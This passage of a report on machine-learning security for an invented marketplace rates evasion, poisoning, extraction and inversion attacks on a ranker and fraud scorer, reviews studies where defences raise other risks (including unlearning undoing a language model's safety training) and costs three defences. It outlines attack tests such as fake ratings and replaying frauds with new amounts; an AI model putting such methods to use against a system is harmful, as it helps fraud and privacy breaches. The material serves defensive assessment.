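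| Ranker: evasion | Shopper accounts, listings | Seller | Incident | Give a dummy product ten fake ratings and measure its exposure that day | Medium |
| Ranker: poisoning | The same | Seller | Incident | Measure the same product after retraining | Medium |
| Ranker: extraction | Search pages | Seller planning a manipulation | Laboratory | Try to reproduce the top-ten lists from a fixed number of browsing sessions | Low |
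| Ranker: inversion | Public "also bought" lists | Acquaintance of a shopper | Deployed system | Make one test purchase and see which lists move | Low |
| Fraud: evasion | Checkout page | Card thief | Incident | Replay confirmed frauds with new amounts and hours | Medium |
| Fraud: poisoning | Payments that nobody has disputed yet | The same thief | Laboratory | Replay two months with late labels and with corrected ones | Medium |
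| Fraud: extraction | Checkout page, many stolen cards | Organised gang | Laboratory | Fit a simple model to 100 and then 1,000 decisions | Low; medium for a logistic model |
| Fraud: inversion | Scores, which only staff see | Employee or contractor | Laboratory | Check whether the training set is balanced, then compare losses | Low; medium if balanced |

Both high ratings are for attacks that an ordinary customer or seller can try today. Several of the low ratings depend on the marketplace continuing to hide its scores.

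The loss comparisons in the inversion rows take less compute than a full audit with shadow models, so they can be run first. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) reports that simple statistics from the loss-threshold attack can estimate how many members LiRA would identify at a low false-positive rate. If training has made the model much more certain about its training records, the best of these statistics is the share of records outside the training set that the loss attack correctly rules out. If the effect is weaker, the AUC is better. An owner could run the full audit only on models whose estimate is close to the pass limit.

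### When one defence raises another risk

*Amulet* separates two problems: a defence can raise a risk it was never meant to address, and two defences can weaken each other.

Adversarial training is the best-known example of a defence that raises another risk. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference against image models protected by six evasion defences. All six made the attack more successful. They measured the attacker's *advantage*, which is twice the accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. It rose to up to 4.5 times the undefended level on face images, 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 and twice on small clothing images. For example, an attacker who is right 55% of the time has an advantage of 10%. Multiplying that by 3.5 gives an advantage of 35%, which means being right 67.5% of the time.

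The leak grows because adversarial training makes the model give the same answer throughout a small area around each training image, so each image has more influence on the model. The model then performs much better on its training images than on new ones. One robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the study labelled 99% of training images and 87% of new ones correctly, a gap of 12 points, compared with five points for an undefended classifier.

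Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, used the stronger LiRA attack. Against a CIFAR-10 model trained on PGD images, it identified 20.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They report no undefended model, so we can't tell how much of the leak the defence caused. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, leaked less (12.1%) and resisted evasion better, so an owner should compare methods before accepting the leak.

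Adding private training, even with a small amount of noise, reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 81% to below 39% and accuracy under attack from 36% to 24%. Luo and Li's own method penalises the model when its losses vary widely within a batch of examples. It cut the share of members identified from 20.3% to 12.4% and lowered accuracy by about one point, but it gives no formal guarantee.

The marketplace can probably accept this trade for its image classifier, because evasion is rated high and sellers never see the scores that LiRA needs. A hospital with a classifier trained on patients' scans might reject it.

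Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, collected similar findings from the literature. They conjecture that overfitting and memorisation cause most of these side effects. Their survey gives a reviewer a list of places to look:

| Measure | What it is for | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Evasion | Membership inference, data reconstruction and extraction |
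| Removing unusual training examples | Poisoning | Membership inference, because the retrained model memorises other records instead |
| Differential privacy | Inversion | Evasion, and accuracy for rare groups |
| Watermarks | Proving extraction | Probably inversion, though nobody had tested this directly |
| Explanations | Helping customers | All four attack classes |

Some entries in the table rest on only a few papers, and the evidence on differential privacy and evasion is mixed, so the table can suggest what to test but can't replace testing.

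*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 700 combinations of defences on a small CIFAR-10 classifier to find which ones weaken each other. Adversarial training conflicted with differential privacy, watermarks and fingerprints. An owner who hardens an image model may therefore lose the ability to prove that somebody copied it. Some combinations helped, such as removing outliers before adversarial training, which improved both defences. Swapping the order of outlier removal and watermarking, both applied before adversarial training, changed watermark detection by more than 5%. The study left out tools for tabular data, so its results don't cover fraud scorers.

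### Updates to a language model

Defences for language models have side effects as well. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) checked 32 defended models for changes in safety, fairness and privacy risks that the defence did not target. Of the 166 checks, 128 (77.1%) found a statistically significant change, usually for the worse. Chance alone would produce about eight at the common 5% significance level. Simple questions sometimes missed a privacy leak that a data-extraction attack then revealed.

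A marketplace usually adds defences one after another. Suppose it has trained its assistant to resist harmful requests, and a customer then asks it to delete a chat. The marketplace applies *unlearning*, further training meant to remove particular data from a model. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested sequences like this on six models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the share of the earlier defence's benefit that the later one undid:

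(risk after both − risk after the first) / (risk before any defence − risk after the first)

For the smallest Llama model, safety training cut the rate of harmful answers from about 65% to 46.7%, but unlearning then raised it to 51.0%, undoing 23% of the benefit. With the same two methods in the same order, the rate for a larger Gemma model fell further, from 26.7% to 14.4%.

Across all combinations, the later defence worked but weakened the earlier one in 57 of 144 cases. Safety got worse in nine of the 24 cases where unlearning followed safety training. Each case was a single training run, so these counts don't show how often the same update would weaken the earlier defence if repeated. The marketplace still has good reason to rerun its jailbreak tests after every deletion request that changes the model.

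### Private training when fraud is rare

Differential privacy reduces accuracy little when thousands of records show the same pattern, but fraud models often have only a few records to learn a pattern from. Duddu and colleagues report that private training widens the accuracy gap between common and rare groups, and that a stronger privacy guarantee widens it more.

Oversampling, the usual remedy for rare classes, works badly with private training. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) proves that copying each rare record *k* times multiplies ε by *k* + 1, because one person's data now appears *k* + 1 times. The marketplace has 1,000 frauds and 999,000 honest payments a month. To balance them it would add 998 copies of each fraud, and a guarantee of ε = 1 would become ε = 999, which is useless. SMOTE, a popular method that blends neighbouring rare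 records into new ones, is worse for the same number of added records. With 20 features and one blended record per fraud, the paper's formula turns ε = 1 into about 272, whereas one copy per fraud would give ε = 2.

Private synthetic data did best on average in their experiments. The owner builds a differentially private statistical description of the data, draws as many artificial frauds from it as needed, and trains an ordinary tree model on the synthetic data. The description becomes less accurate as the number of features grows, so for data with many features they suggest a simple private model that gives more weight to errors on the rare class. A private neural network did poorly even with such weights. The experiments used standard test datasets, with fraud as a motivating example, so the marketplace would have to measure the loss in performance on its own payments.

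### Explanations and retraining

Customers have good reasons to want an explanation when a company refuses a payment, but the form of the explanation determines what it leaks. A list of the features that counted most shows a thief what to change next. A counterfactual reveals more, because it gives a point on the model's decision boundary. Some systems show the training records that most influenced the decision, which directly exposes other people's data.

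The marketplace can help an honest shopper without explaining the boundary. It can give everyone the same general reason and offer a way to continue, such as confirming the payment in the bank's app. An employee can discuss details with a customer who has proved their identity.

Frequent retraining also affects several cells. It helps the scorer keep up with new shopping habits and makes a stolen copy go out of date sooner. In the earlier example, a copy of a logistic scorer cost €8,270 and supported €12,000 of fraud before the next retraining. Retraining twice as often would halve that gain to €6,000 and lower the ratio of gain to cost from 1.5 to 0.7, so the copy would cost more than it gained. But missed frauds would also enter the training data sooner, when fewer cardholders had disputed them, so more would be labelled legitimate. The replay test can show which schedule leads to smaller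 losses.

### One budget and three defences

Suppose the marketplace starts showing sellers the fraud score of each order so that they can hold back suspicious parcels. Thieves open seller accounts, send themselves test payments and read the scores, then use what they learn to buy goods elsewhere on the site. In this invented example, they run 100 campaigns a year. Each campaign gets eight payments through, and each payment costs the marketplace €220, so it loses €176,000 a year.

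There is also a 2% chance each year that a contractor with access to the score logs will reveal that somebody is in the training data. Because the marketplace has balanced its training set, being in it would suggest possible fraud. The incident would cost €400,000, so the expected loss is €8,000 a year.

The marketplace can afford one of three defences:

- **Query monitoring** stops 60% of the campaigns. It also blocks 1,200 of the year's 12 million payments by mistake, at €15 each.
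- **Score removal** makes the search less profitable, so only 30 campaigns remain. But honest sellers had used the scores to stop 200 frauds a year, and those now succeed.
- **Private training** removes 90% of the expected loss from exposure. It lowers the scorer's true-positive rate from 80% to 78%, so the scorer misses 240 more frauds a year.

| Defence | Loss avoided | Cost of false blocks | Cost of extra missed fraud | Running cost | Net benefit |
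|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query monitoring | €105,600 | €18,000 | None | €40,000 | €47,600 |
| Score removal | €123,200 | None | €44,000 | €5,000 | €74,200 |
| Private training | €7,200 | None | €52,800 | €15,000 | −€60,600 |

Removing scores is the best choice, but only if sellers make little use of them. If sellers use the scores to stop 321 or more frauds a year instead of 200, monitoring becomes the better choice. At 200, monitoring would still come second even if false blocks cost nothing.

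Private training would lose money even if it didn't reduce accuracy. On these figures, it would have to prevent an exposure costing about €7.9 million to be a better investment than score removal. A company might still choose it because the law or a promise to customers requires it.

The marketplace shouldn't simply add the benefits of two defences. Once it has removed the scores, the remaining 30 campaigns cost €52,800 a year. Monitoring would save €31,680 of that but cost €58,000. Showing sellers only a "check this order" warning might be a cheaper compromise, since it would preserve many of their checks and reveal little more than a label.

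### What a reviewer should ask to see

1. **The threat model behind each test.** It should state what the tester could see and how many tries they had. A test with full scores gives a cautious estimate for a checkout page that shows only decisions, but the reverse is misleading.
2. **Adaptive attacks.** Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, found that existing defences against membership inference were less effective than their designers had reported, once they used better attacks. The reviewer should ask who designed the attack and whether they knew how the defence worked.
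3. **The defence running on the owner's system.** Of the 35 published defences that Sharma and colleagues examined, 11 had no public code. Of the 20 for images that did, six had faults that the team couldn't repair.
4. **The uncertainty.** Each rate needs the number of attempts, the number of training runs and a margin of error, even when no attack succeeded.
5. **The harm to honest users.** Averages can hide this, so the report should count false blocks separately for groups such as new sellers and shoppers abroad, and give the time it takes to correct a mistake.
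6. **A named owner for each remaining risk.** This person needs the authority to spend money on the risk or switch the system off. The map should record the loss they have accepted and the date on which they must decide again.

### When to test again

A change to the system can invalidate part of the map overnight:

| Event | Cells to test again |
|---|---|
| A new output field, such as a score, an explanation or token probabilities | Evasion, extraction and inversion for that model |
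| A new data source or a different retraining schedule | Poisoning and inversion |
| A new tool permission, such as a higher refund limit | Evasion of the assistant, by customers and by sellers |
| A new model version, including a supplier's update | All four attacks on that model |
| A new defence, or a changed one | All four attacks on that model |
| A clear rise in the ratio of loss on new records to loss on training records | Inversion |

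The last row uses the cheap monitoring signal that Jebreel and Sánchez found to track LiRA's success.

A fraud scorer retrained every week goes through 52 versions a year, too many to test fully. The marketplace can automate the first test in each cell, run it on every version, and repeat the full tests each quarter or whenever the results of a first test get noticeably worse. Each entry in the map should give the version tested. If that version is no longer in use and nobody has run even the first test on its replacement, the rating should change to "unknown".
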